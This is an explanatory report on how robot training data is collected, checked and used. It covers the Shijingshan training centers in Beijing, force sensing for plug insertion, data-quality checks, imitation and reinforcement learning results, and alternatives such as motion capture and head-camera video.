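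Cameras help least when the plug reaches the socket. The plug and the robot's fingers cover the opening, and a plug stuck on the rim looks almost the same as one that has started to slide in. If an image 640 pixels wide shows an area 20 cm across, each pixel covers 0.3 mm, so a small misalignment may not be visible. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second also misses what happens between frames, and a plug moving at 5 cm a second travels 1.7 mm in that time.

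Force readings distinguish situations that look alike on camera. In simplified form, the pattern for a USB plug is:

| Situation | Force along the plug | Sideways force | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the socket | Almost none | Almost none | Free |
| Caught on one side of the rim | Rises quickly | Noticeable | Stops at the opening |
| Upside down | Rises quickly | Little | Stops at the opening |
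| Sliding in | Moderate, from friction | Little | Continues |
| Fully inserted | Rises sharply | Little | Stops at full depth |
| Coming out | Pull builds up, then drops | Little | Starts suddenly |

The direction of the sideways force shows which way to shift the plug. If the plug stops at the opening with hardly any sideways force, it may be the wrong way up. A model trained only on images and joint angles gets no direct measurement of these forces, although the forces on the arm's joints can roughly indicate them.

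The sensors made by Tashan, which runs phase three, measure both pressing and sideways forces. Tashan's brochure *AI触觉传感器* (roughly, "AI touch sensors," 2025) also lists deformation, texture, temperature and the approach of an object before contact. Tashan's Dong Jianqiang gave China Daily the examples of eggs, potato chips and tofu. To handle such delicate objects, a robot has to sense how they change shape when touched and how they recover when released. A camera may show a dent in a block of tofu only after the tofu is damaged.

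According to Sputnik, phase two teaches robots what to do with an object and phase three how much force to use. The division is less strict in practice, since Leju, which supplies the phase-two robots, released its own touch recordings in December 2025. Leju Robotics' *LET* (2025) describes the fingertip sensor as 6×12×5, which probably means a grid of 72 points on each of five fingertips, or 360 readings at a time.

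Touch data is still rare. Only about 12,000 of the 310,000 recordings in RoboMIND 2.0, or 4%, include it. Hou and colleagues found that it improved performance in delicate tasks. But the readings depend on the sensor's shape and material, so a model trained with one kind of fingertip may not work with another.

### Hesitations, wrong labels and failed attempts

For RoboMIND 2.0, staff first checked a random sample of each day's recordings and reported any problems to the operators. Inspectors then watched the remaining videos for twelve kinds of fault. In the fruit task, the trainer might hesitate above the orange, need two attempts to grasp it, knock the box or move too fast. The orange might land next to the box, or the trainer might stop recording before the arm is back in its starting position. Equipment can also cause faults, such as frozen images or a shaking arm. The inspectors noted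 the time of each fault and discarded, corrected or re-recorded the sequence.

A hesitation can make the training data worse even when the orange ends up in the box. A two-second pause adds 60 steps in which the picture shows an orange within reach and the command is to stay still. That is a fifth of the data in a ten-second recording. A model that imitates the pause may stop in front of the fruit. Small corrections also make the annotators' work harder, according to Our China Story, because it is difficult to tell where one movement ends and the next begins.

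The same corrections can be useful in other tasks. When a USB plug catches on the rim of a socket, moving it slightly until it slips in is part of the skill. The rules for the fruit task are a poor fit here, because an inspector who rejected every repeated adjustment would remove the examples a model needs most.

If the label names an apple but the video shows an orange, the model learns a false connection between words and objects, even when the movement is perfect. The Qwen team used AI models that process both images and text to compare each step with its description. When the first model found a mismatch or gave an uncertain result, several others voted. The team also used the recorded joint angles to draw the robot onto the video image and checked whether the drawing covered the real robot. A poor match indicates that the video and the joint data do not belong together.

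Centers disagree about whether to keep recordings of failed attempts. CAICT reports that some discard complete failures but keep clumsy successes, while others discard everything that departs from the instructions. The phase-two team keeps some failures. A recording in which the orange slips and the trainer picks it up again is probably worth keeping, because it shows how to recover. One in which the orange falls can also help, if the label marks it as a failure and the training method can use bad examples. A method that only imitates would learn to drop the orange. Recordings with missing images or scrambled joint data are useless for this purpose because they don't reliably show what went wrong.

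### Why 81% of one group of recordings failed a check

Watching videos does not reveal every fault. CAICT cites a finding by the Qwen team that 81% of the RoboMIND recordings from UR arms, which are industrial arms made by Universal Robots, failed an alignment check. Both releases of RoboMIND include these arms, and the Qwen team does not specify which release the figure refers to.

The test compared the commands sent to the arm with the movements its joints then made. A joint should move with or after its command. For each joint, the Qwen team smoothed the two curves, shifted one against the other to find the best match, and calculated how often both moved in the same direction. Two unrelated curves would agree about half the time. The team typically required agreement of 60% to 70% and excluded a recording if any joint fell short.

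Because the team shifted the curves first, a constant delay should not cause a failure. The team lists unsynchronized clocks and lost data packets as general causes of misalignment. Unsynchronized clocks could explain a delay that changes during the recording, and lost packets could explain gaps in the commands. Either fault could occur even when the video shows the orange landing neatly in the box.

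One bad joint out of a UR arm's six is enough to exclude a recording, so the result does not mean that 81% of the UR data points are wrong. If each joint failed independently in 24% of recordings, about 81% of recordings would have at least one failure. Joints that share a clock probably fail together more often than independent joints would, so the calculation only illustrates how strict the rule is. The figure also does not apply to RoboMIND as a whole. The Qwen team still took about 1,400 hours from the two releases, and *SWAM* (2026), a more recent robot model, also uses RoboMIND data. *SWAM*'s initial checks look for missing or invalid values, so they would not detect commands that are out of step with the movements.

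Some faults can be repaired. The Qwen team calculated the hand's position from the recorded joint angles, the reverse of inverse kinematics, and compared it with the position in the file. In the two-joint example, angles of 0° and 90° put the hand 30 cm above the shoulder. If the file puts it 30 cm below, someone probably measured the elbow angle in the opposite direction. The team found that different datasets used different conventions for the same robot model, and it could correct many such errors without discarding the recordings.

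CAICT uses the 81% figure to show how much work lies between collecting data and training a model with it. It warns that developers can't use all the data a center can record. The item totals published for Shijingshan don't show how many recordings would pass a test like the Qwen team's.

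## What robots learn from the data

After checking and repairing the recordings, a developer uses them to train a model. Developers usually start with imitation learning, adjusting the model until it chooses roughly the movements a trainer made in the same situations. Most of what a training center produces is for this method, so the value of the recordings depends on how much a robot can learn by imitation.

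### Copying the trainer's movements

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Slightly simplified, its training objective is:

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a | o, c) ]

- θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- D is the collection of recordings, and E_D is the average over it.
- o is what the robot observes: recent camera images and joint positions.
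- c is the instruction, with any other information the developer adds.
- a is the stretch of movement that the recording contains next.
- π_θ(a | o, c) is the probability the model gives to that movement.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the trainer's recorded movements as likely as possible, given the images and the instruction. The logarithm makes the objective sensitive to movements with a low probability under the model. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%, because both double. Faulty recordings do damage partly because of this sensitivity. If a recording pairs the command to close the gripper with an image taken too early, training strongly favors a movement that correctly had a low probability before.

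Each of a robot's joints can take any angle in its range, so the robot doesn't choose from a short list of movements. π0.7 therefore uses flow matching, which trains a model to turn random numbers into movements. Suppose the recorded gripper opening is 60 mm and the random starting number is 20 mm. During training, the software picks a point between them, such as 30 mm, and the model has to predict the change from the random number to the recorded value, here +40 mm. When the robot is working, there is no recorded value, so the model starts from a random number and uses its predictions to adjust that number in five small steps.

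It does this for all the joints and for 50 successive commands at once, which cover one second of movement on most of the firm's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then predicts again from new images. Flow matching maximizes an approximation of the objective above, not the exact probability.

The method also works when trainers do the same task differently. If half of them grasp an orange from the left and half from the right, a model that predicts the average movement would send the gripper into the middle of the fruit. A flow-matching model can generate either grasp, but training does not teach it which is better, because the objective is to reproduce whatever movements the trainers made.

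### Why small errors add up

A robot has to get every step of a task right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 20 steps 99% of the time, the robot would need about 99.95% per step.

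In practice, an error in one step makes errors in later steps more likely. If a gripper stops a centimeter too far to the left, the camera gets a view that few demonstrations contain, because trainers rarely stop there. The model's next prediction is then less reliable, and the arm can drift further from anything in the data. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) treat these compounding errors as a known weakness of imitation, and add that a robot trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrations.

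If the robot notices a failed step and can retry it once with the same 99% chance of success, its success rate rises to 99.99% per step and 99.8% over 20 steps. This is a good argument for keeping recordings that show recovery from a failed step.

### Pretraining on many tasks, post-training on one

Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining uses data from many tasks and often many robots, and post-training continues with data for one robot or task. Both stages can use the imitation objective and data from a training center.

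The robotics company Generalist AI has published some of the clearest evidence that more pretraining data helps. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. The company pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of this data, then post-trained each on the same 16 groups of tasks. Different people collected the post-training data in different places, so the model could not simply have memorized the test settings.

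The error in predicting the next movement fell as the amount of pretraining data, D, increased, following a power law, L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and ten times the data would cut it by about 21%. More data keeps reducing the error, but each further reduction takes more data than the last.

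Robots also succeeded more often after more pretraining, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model was running. The improvement was already large with only 5.6 hours of post-training data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of post-training data, so task-specific recordings were still needed.

In April 2026, Generalist presented GEN-1, which it pretrained on over 500,000 hours of data and then adapted with about one hour of robot data per task. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

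| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The much-quoted average of 99% matches these three tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach that rate. The step from 19% to 64% is the better measure of what pretraining contributes, because the model design stayed the same. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, besides changing the data, the company used more computing power, new training methods and learning from the robot's own attempts.

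Unlike Shijingshan, Generalist collected this data from people who wore low-cost devices while they did ordinary work. The pretraining of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 used no robot data. The company presents GEN-1 as proof that a model can become highly reliable without a large teleoperation dataset. The result is good evidence for collecting more data about physical work, but it does not show that more teleoperation would have the same effect. If anything, it suggests that teleoperation centers must compete with a cheaper source of pretraining data.

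Physical Intelligence has more direct evidence that recordings made with robots are useful. Amin and colleagues pretrained π∗0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, and its final version succeeded about 90% of the time or more on most of their test tasks. They did not compare these demonstrations with the same number of hours from wearable devices, so it is still hard to tell which approach works better.

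If a task needs only one hour of robot data, customers would also need to buy less of it. At the low end of the earlier estimate, phase two records 60,000 hours a year, enough at GEN-1's rate for 60,000 tasks, which is more than any customer base needs. Harder tasks and humanoid robots may well require more than an hour, but the comparison suggests that a center cannot count on selling thousands of hours for every skill.

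The amount of data needed has continued to fall. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or a zipper. The model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 83% of the time after five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small adjustments to its parameters. By comparison, the instructor in Xiong'an needed more than 1,000 repetitions to teach a robot to pick something up. A success rate of 83% is still too low for most paid work, and the last few percentage points may need far more data than the first 83.

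### More places or more repetitions?

A center can record the same task many times in one mock kitchen or a few times each in many kitchens. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, tested which works better. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials with real robots. They too collected their demonstrations without a robot, using hand-held grippers.

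Researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations of each of two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in each of 32 places, using a different object in each place. They then trained models on different numbers of places and demonstrations and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Performance improved steadily with the number of places. More demonstrations in the same place helped at first and then made almost no difference. With 32 places, extra demonstrations stopped helping at about 1,600 in total, or 50 per place.

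The researchers then applied this recipe to folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In places where no data had been collected, the robots succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers. By the study's formula, raising the score on the mouse task to 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, about 37 times as many as the recipe uses. The researchers did not test that prediction.

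They also found that a model's error in predicting recorded movements often did not indicate how well the robot would perform. GEN-0's robot trials therefore deserve more weight than its smooth error curves.

Later work with much larger models supports the emphasis on variety. Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained π0.7. The resulting model did clearly worse on new short tasks than a version trained without a random 20%. Generalist also concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume, after pretraining models on eight datasets. Its published evidence is less striking, since prediction error differed by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets.

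Robots trained on varied data can still struggle with unfamiliar tasks and places. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a humanoid robot that had to walk and handle objects in simulated homes. Success fell sharply in unfamiliar rooms and on unfamiliar tasks. Extra demonstrations helped some models and tasks more than others, so a fixed number such as 50 per place is unlikely to suit every robot.

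These findings are a problem for a center that measures its output in items. By the earlier estimate, phase two can record each of its 15,000 drills about 400 times a year. The study suggests that most of those repetitions add little if they take place in the same mock room. Changing the lamp and the cup helps, but 16 settings in one building cannot provide as much variety as 32 different kitchens. Wang Qiang, who directs the site, told China Daily (2025) that robots become intelligent by practicing in different environments. CAICT lists insufficient variety among the main problems of China's training centers.

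Repetition is more useful when the customer wants a robot for one workstation. The robot does not have to cope with unfamiliar kitchens, and data from an exact copy of the workplace may be what it needs. Data from different kinds of robots can also be useful. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although the firm had recorded laundry folding only on other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as ten experienced operators controlling those arms for this task for the first time. This result supports phase three's plan to gather data from many robot designs, but also suggests that trainers need not record every task on every design.

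### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot can go beyond its demonstrations by trying a task and learning from the result. This is reinforcement learning, the approach planned for the robot "kindergarten" in Shijingshan. Developers usually begin with imitation, because a robot that moves at random would almost never make a coffee, so it would have few successes to learn from.

In Amin and colleagues' method, the robot attempts the task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People then mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second neural network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete. The robot loses one point for every step it takes, so an estimate of −100 means that 100 steps remain.

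Suppose the estimate is −100 and the robot works for ten steps. If the new estimate is −80, the movement was worth −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because it saved ten steps compared with the network's earlier estimate. If the robot fumbles and the new estimate is −105, the result is −15. The software labels movements above a threshold as positive and the others as negative, then trains the model on all of them, with the label as part of the input. When the robot goes back to work, the developer asks the model for positive movements.

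This more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour in espresso making and varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. Even learning from experience can take many hours of robot time, however. For assembling cardboard boxes, the team ran two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second.

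π0.7 reuses such attempts to train a general model. Each recording carries labels for its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry data, from the best 30% of recordings up to all of them. With labels, the model improved as the dataset grew, although the average quality fell. Without them, more data could make it worse. Centers that discard clumsy recordings may therefore be throwing away useful material, provided someone labels it carefully. The robot attempts behind π0.7 came from Physical Intelligence's own tests and training runs, not from robots working for customers.

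AgiBot has come closer to continuous learning. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 of the company's two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four were shop restocking tasks, and the others were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The robots uploaded every attempt, successful or not, to a central computer, which trained one shared model and regularly sent updates back to all the robots. Each training method ran for four hours, which produced about 60 hours of new data across the 16 robots.

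| Training method | Shop tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Further imitation, using successful attempts and corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Physical Intelligence's method, rebuilt by AgiBot | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| AgiBot's method, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| AgiBot's method with new attempts | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Imitation was nearly good enough for the short shop tasks once the robots had practiced. Learning by trial and error helped most on the long tasks, which take three to five minutes, as expected given that errors accumulate over time. It also cut the average time to finish those tasks by about 24 seconds compared with imitation alone.

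The 0.91 for long tasks is an average score per step, not a success rate. Evaluators gave each step one point, half a point if the robot needed a retry or made a small mistake, and zero if it failed. The tea task scored 0.89. If the task has seven steps, the robot lost an average of 0.77 points per attempt. It could have got this score by always serving the tea but retrying one or two steps, or by failing a step in about three attempts out of four. The rebuilt rival method may also perform worse than the original, so the improvement over imitation is more reliable than the ranking of the two companies.

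Leju Robotics, which supplies phase two, seems to be moving in the same direction. In April 2026 it launched a second version of its training ground, which a Chinese trade column described as a move from teaching robots to do work toward letting them learn it themselves. If that happens, trainers will probably spend less time demonstrating tasks and more time correcting the robots.

### A plug, 15 seconds and 99%

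How good does a robot have to be for factory work? The Chinese government's 2026 planning form for training robots in real workplaces includes a sample entry that gives a useful yardstick. Before a battery pack leaves the factory, a worker connects and disconnects test plugs that carry several hundred volts, at the risk of an electric arc. The products vary and come in small batches, which makes ordinary automation difficult. The sample sets these targets for a robot:

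- position the plug within 0.5 mm and 0.5°
- take no more than 15 seconds for each connection and removal
- succeed at least 99% of the time
- recognize the parts and the state of the connection at least 98% of the time

The entry is a model answer for applicants and includes a goal of having ten robots in use in November 2026. It contains no results from any robot.

The position target is strict. At 0.3 mm per camera pixel, as in the earlier USB example, the whole tolerance would be less than two pixels. The recognition target is lower than the success target, which makes sense only if the robot can notice a wrong identification and look again.

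At 15 seconds per cycle, a robot completes 1,920 cycles in an eight-hour shift. With a 99% success rate, it would still fail about 19 times, and ten such robots would need help around 190 times. A tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that a robot's true success rate is at least 99%. GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row, which a robot with a true rate of exactly 99% would do about 13% of the time. Its run of 1,800 packed blocks is much stronger evidence, though for an easier task.

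The published results come close to parts of the yardstick:

| Robot or model | Task | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sample | Connecting and removing a battery test plug | At least 99% | At most 15 s |
| GEN-1 | Folding a box | 99% | 12.1 s |
| GEN-1 | Packing a phone | 99% | 15.5 s |
| AgiBot's method | Restocking a shop | 97–100% | Not stated |
| π∗0.6 | Folding and labeling a factory box | About 90% for each stage | Limit of 600 s |
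| Tsinghua study | Unplugging a charger in a new place | 90% | Not stated |

GEN-1's speed and reliability are in the right range, but folding cardboard does not require half-millimeter accuracy. Unplugging a charger is the closest match to the battery task, but it leaves out the harder half, putting the plug in. None of these results shows a robot meeting all the targets at once. They come from the developers' own tests, and a factory would add shift work, worn parts and unexpected deliveries.

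Chinese factories have begun to buy such robots. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025), the car-parts supplier Fulin ordered nearly 100 of AgiBot's wheeled, two-armed robots for a plant in Mianyang. AgiBot called the deal a move from testing to large-scale commercial use. The order shows that a manufacturer was willing to pay for the robots, but not how quickly or reliably they work. Zhu Kai estimates that fewer than 1,150 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical production work, which would make successful projects like the one in Mianyang possible but exceptional.

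### What is known about robots trained at Shijingshan

It is unclear how often robots trained at Shijingshan succeed at a customer's task, how fast they are, or which of them have gone on to paid work. The widely reported figures for the center count robots, trainers, settings and recordings, which measure only how much practice takes place there.

The Beijing government shows the Kuavo robots cleaning tables and sorting garbage, and credits them with mastering atomic skills, but does not define mastery. The definition matters because a robot that succeeds at each of the three steps in the fruit task 90% of the time would complete the whole task only 73% of the time. A success rate for phase three's work with USB plugs would be especially informative, since that work is the closest to the government's battery example.

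Customers who order data for a particular workplace often set a target success rate, so they probably have some of the missing numbers. Leju and its customers may have commercial reasons to keep the results private, particularly if the rates are modest.

Even a good result would be hard to credit to the center, because a customer can combine Shijingshan's recordings with other data, train its own model and run it on robots that have never been in Beijing. A fair test would train the same model with and without the center's recordings and compare the two at the customer's workplace, much as Ai and colleagues did when they removed a fifth of their data. The test would also show whether a customer needs more hours of recordings or recordings from more places.

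## Other ways of collecting robot data, and why phase one was rebuilt

RealMan's robots left phase one in 2026, less than 18 months after the site opened. When a reporter visited the reopened site for Yicai's *具身赛道“遮羞布”被揭开* (2026), it had far fewer robots and mock workplaces, and most of the people collecting data wore motion-capture suits or other recording equipment.

It is unclear exactly when RealMan left the training center. Company records show that it moved its registered address from the center to Chaoyang, another Beijing district, in late May. On 28 August, Southern Metropolis Daily reported that the center had stopped operating and that RealMan had recently withdrawn. The robots probably left between those dates, though a company can change its address before or after it moves its equipment.

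### Two accounts of the closure

Zhongguancun Tongli, which operates the site, told Yicai that RealMan had not met the agreed goals. The plan was to get a data pipeline working first, then collect data on a large scale and develop models. According to the head of Tongli, RealMan's teleoperation did not suit the direction of the upgrade, and its data fell short in quality and precision. Tongli also said the data brought in too little money relative to the site's running costs. Yicai gives no measurements of the shortfall, so it is hard to tell whether the robots' movements were inaccurate, the recordings were badly synchronized, or customers wanted something else.

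RealMan blamed the setting. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *睿尔曼智能回应停运机器人数采中心* (2026), a company representative said that a closed hall with fixed lighting and few scenes produces data that is "too clean", so robots trained on it cope poorly with new surroundings. RealMan's board secretary replied similarly to an investor on China.com, calling the site version 1.0 of the company's data collection and still essentially a "laboratory scene".

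The company had described the same hall very differently a year earlier. MBTmag's *RealMan Launches a Pioneering Humanoid Robotics Data Training Center in Beijing* says it had "ten real-world environments", built to make the data realistic, and lists poor generalization between settings among the problems the center would solve. RealMan may have learned from experience that mock workplaces were not enough. It also started preparing for a stock market listing in August 2026, which gave it a reason to present the closure as a planned upgrade. Tongli had a new technology to promote. Industry sources told Yicai that RealMan and the local government had disagreed about their cooperation, while Tongli called the departure a choice of technology and partner.

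The two accounts are compatible, because they criticize different parts of the old arrangement, which was teleoperation in a hall. RealMan now has people control robots remotely in factories and warehouses instead. Tongli still uses a hall but has largely replaced teleoperation with motion capture. Each company still has the problem the other criticized. Tongli still records staged scenes, and working in real warehouses does not make RealMan's operators more precise.

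### Motion capture

Tongli leads the rebuilt site with Luster, a Chinese machine-vision company. Beijing Youth Daily reports that more than ten other robotics companies take part. Staff in motion-capture suits walk, step around obstacles, and pick up and put down boxes.

Optical motion capture uses cameras around the room to follow points on the body. Software calculates each point's position from where the cameras' lines of sight to it cross. According to CAICT, such a system costs several hundred thousand to a million yuan, and phase two has one. Inertial suits are cheaper and work almost anywhere. Their sensors measure acceleration and rotation but cannot determine an absolute position, and small errors build up. A constant error of 0.01 meters per second squared in measured acceleration would put the estimated position off by half a meter after 10 seconds and by 18 meters after a minute.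 Practical systems therefore have to correct the estimate, for example by assuming that a foot on the floor is standing still.

Software fits a skeleton to the measured points and then transfers its posture to the robot, a step called retargeting. The movement may come out distorted because the robot's limb lengths and joint limits differ from a person's, and the robot may fall because its weight is distributed differently. Beijing Daily reports that phase one uses the recordings for reinforcement learning. Typically, a simulated robot earns points for staying close to the recorded movement and loses them when it falls, until it learns its own way of keeping its balance.

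Motion capture does not record what a robot's cameras would see, how hard the hands press, or how much an object weighs. For example, when a person leans back because the box they are carrying is heavy, the suit records the lean but not the weight.

Shi Guangyao of Yuanke Shijie, the company that supplies the site's technology, told Beijing Daily that recording people produces better data than the previous method, produces more of it per hour, and yields data that suits robots of different brands. The last two claims are plausible, because a person moving freely is faster than one steering a robot, and a recording without robot joints is not tied to one manufacturer. The lack of robot joints also means that someone must retarget the recording before any robot can use it. Beijing Daily gives no figures to support the claim that the data is better.

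### 4D Gaussian capture

The rebuilt site also has a ring of cameras for what its operators call 4D Gaussian capture. This method reconstructs a scene in three dimensions as it changes over time, so software can show it from positions where there was no camera.

The software represents the scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each has a position, a size and shape, a color and an opacity. The name comes from the Gaussian function, the bell curve of statistics, because each blob is densest in the middle and fades toward its edge. To draw an image, the software follows the line of sight behind each pixel and adds up the blobs it meets, from front to back:

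C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here C is the pixel's color, cᵢ is the color of the i-th blob and αᵢ is its opacity at that point. Suppose the line first meets an orange blob with an opacity of 60% and then a gray one with 50%. The orange blob supplies 60% of the color. The gray blob supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%, and whatever lies behind supplies the last 20%.

The blobs start as a rough guess. The software draws the scene from the position of each real camera, compares the result with the real picture and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Time is the fourth dimension, so the blobs move, turn and change shape along with the objects they represent.

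This is useful for materials that bend. The site plans to record people sewing cloth, and a folding sleeve has no fixed shape that a few tracked points could describe. A developer could also reconstruct a scene of someone packing a box, replace the person with a robot and render the view from the robot's head camera. The hand movements would still need retargeting to the robot.

The cameras can't capture hidden surfaces, so any reconstruction of the inside of a closed fist is a guess. Beijing Daily reports that the system adds contact events and mechanical relationships to the images. Cameras can show when a finger reaches cloth, but software must estimate the force, or another sensor must measure it.

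### World models and simulation

A Gaussian reconstruction reproduces a scene that the cameras recorded. The site's operators want to generate new variations using world models, which predict how a scene will change when something acts in it. After learning from recordings of people packing boxes, a world model could generate versions with a different box, another table or a hand that arrives from the left. Beijing Daily describes this as a way around the cost and limited variety of real recordings.

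A physics simulator can also produce training data. Programmers give it equations for gravity, collisions and friction, and a model of the robot's body. Because the simulator calculates every joint angle and contact force, the recording is complete and needs no retargeting. But if the simulated cloth is stiffer than real cloth, or the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, a robot can learn a movement that works only in simulation.

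World models learn physics from data, so they can imitate materials for which good equations are hard to write. They can also produce convincing pictures of impossible things, such as a tomato that keeps its shape when squeezed. CAICT cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who sees simulated and real data as complementary. Simulation gives developers scale and control, while real data shows the physical limits a robot will meet. CAICT recommends simulation for rare, dangerous or extreme situations.

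Developers of world models still use robot data. Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, fine-tunes its model *ABot-M0.5* with robot data so that it learns which movement leads to a predicted future. Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, uses robot data to correct its world model *DW0.5*. If phase one takes the same approach, it will need robot recordings, and the nearest source is phases two and three.

### Head cameras

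A head-mounted camera is one of the cheapest ways to record people at work, and wearers can use it in their own kitchens and workshops. It records their view of the task, often with sensor readings of head movement. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that most of this footage, like other video, lacks movements a robot could carry out.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) breaks the conversion into robot data into five steps:

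- reconstruct the hand's position and posture in three dimensions
- retarget the wrist and fingertips to the robot, within its joint limits and without collisions
- mask or paint out the human hand and draw the robot in its place
- correct the movement in a physics simulation
- train a model with the result, together with robot data

The first step has to separate the hand's movement from the head's. If the hand appears to move 6 cm to the left while the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the hand has moved 4 cm to the right. Errors in the estimated camera movement therefore become errors in the hand's estimated path.

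Ego2Robot is a project by Alibaba's Qwen team and several Chinese universities and institutes. According to CAICT, it recovers the path of a person's hand from head-camera video, maps it to a robot arm and draws the robot into the image. *Ego2X* (2026) lists it among methods that use inverse kinematics for the mapping, the same calculation that turns a VR operator's hand position into joint angles.

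This can put the robot arm in the right place but leave it unable to hold the object. A person may grip a cup with four fingers and the palm, while a robot with two flat fingers needs to touch it in different places. *Ego2X* therefore reconstructs where the hand touches the object and searches for movements that let a particular robot hand make suitable contact. The painting is also difficult because the software must erase the person's arm without erasing the cup it holds.

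Some researchers try to train robots without robot demonstrations. *HumanEgo* (2026) records video from camera glasses worn by a person, then uses software to replace the person's arm with a virtual gripper. The software also describes each object's position relative to the others, so the height of the table matters less. *EgoEngine* (2026) converts ordinary head-camera video into robot images and movements, and used them to train a robot hand without any demonstrations on a real robot. These results show that the conversion can work, but not how often it works on tasks like plugging in a USB cable, where fractions of a millimeter matter.

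### EgoScale and the value of 20,000 hours of video

In the largest of these tests, *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from NVIDIA and two American universities trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of head-camera video from homes, factories, shops and schools. The videos cover 9,869 scenes, with about two hours per scene. By comparison, phase two would record 3,750 hours a year in each of its 16 settings, based on the low estimate of 60,000 hours a year in total.

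Zheng and colleagues used software to estimate the wrist's path and 21 points on each hand, then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. Because the estimates were noisy, they added 829 hours of more accurate examples recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets.

They pretrained versions of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted hand movements in new human videos. The error followed an almost perfect line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of hours:

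L(D) = a − b log D

D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, rather than by the same percentage as in the power law that Generalist found. The line cannot stay straight forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero, and five measurements do not show where it will bend.

The robots also did better with every increase in human data. In *EgoScale*, lower prediction error therefore went with better performance, at least for one robot and across five versions of the same model. The Tsinghua study of imitation learning, by contrast, had found that prediction error was often a poor guide to how well a robot works.

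Pretraining with human video raised average task completion by more than 55% over a model without it. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Most tasks had about 20 trials, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Small differences on a single task could therefore be due to chance, but the average improvement is too large for chance to explain.

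Zheng and colleagues also used robot data. After training the model on human videos, they trained it on recordings of 344 tasks that both people and robots performed in front of matching cameras, with about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. They then added 100 teleoperated demonstrations for most of the test tasks. This combination gave the best results. After the stage with matched recordings, a single robot demonstration was enough for the model to fold shirts with a success rate of up to 88%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human data makes robot data more effective but does not replace it.

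### Hand-held grippers and gloves

Retargeting is easier if the person does the task with the same kind of gripper as the robot. A popular design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), is a gripper with a handle and a camera. The person opens and closes it while doing the task, and the device records its path, how wide it is open and the view from the wrist. If the robot has the same gripper and camera, the camera images look much the same in training and at work, and the robot only has to move its gripper to the recorded positions.

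As in teleoperation, the person has to move in a way that suits the machine. Folding clothes, for example, takes a special technique, according to CAICT. The device also does not record the joint angles a robot arm would need, and a person can reach around a cupboard door in ways that an arm bolted to a table cannot.

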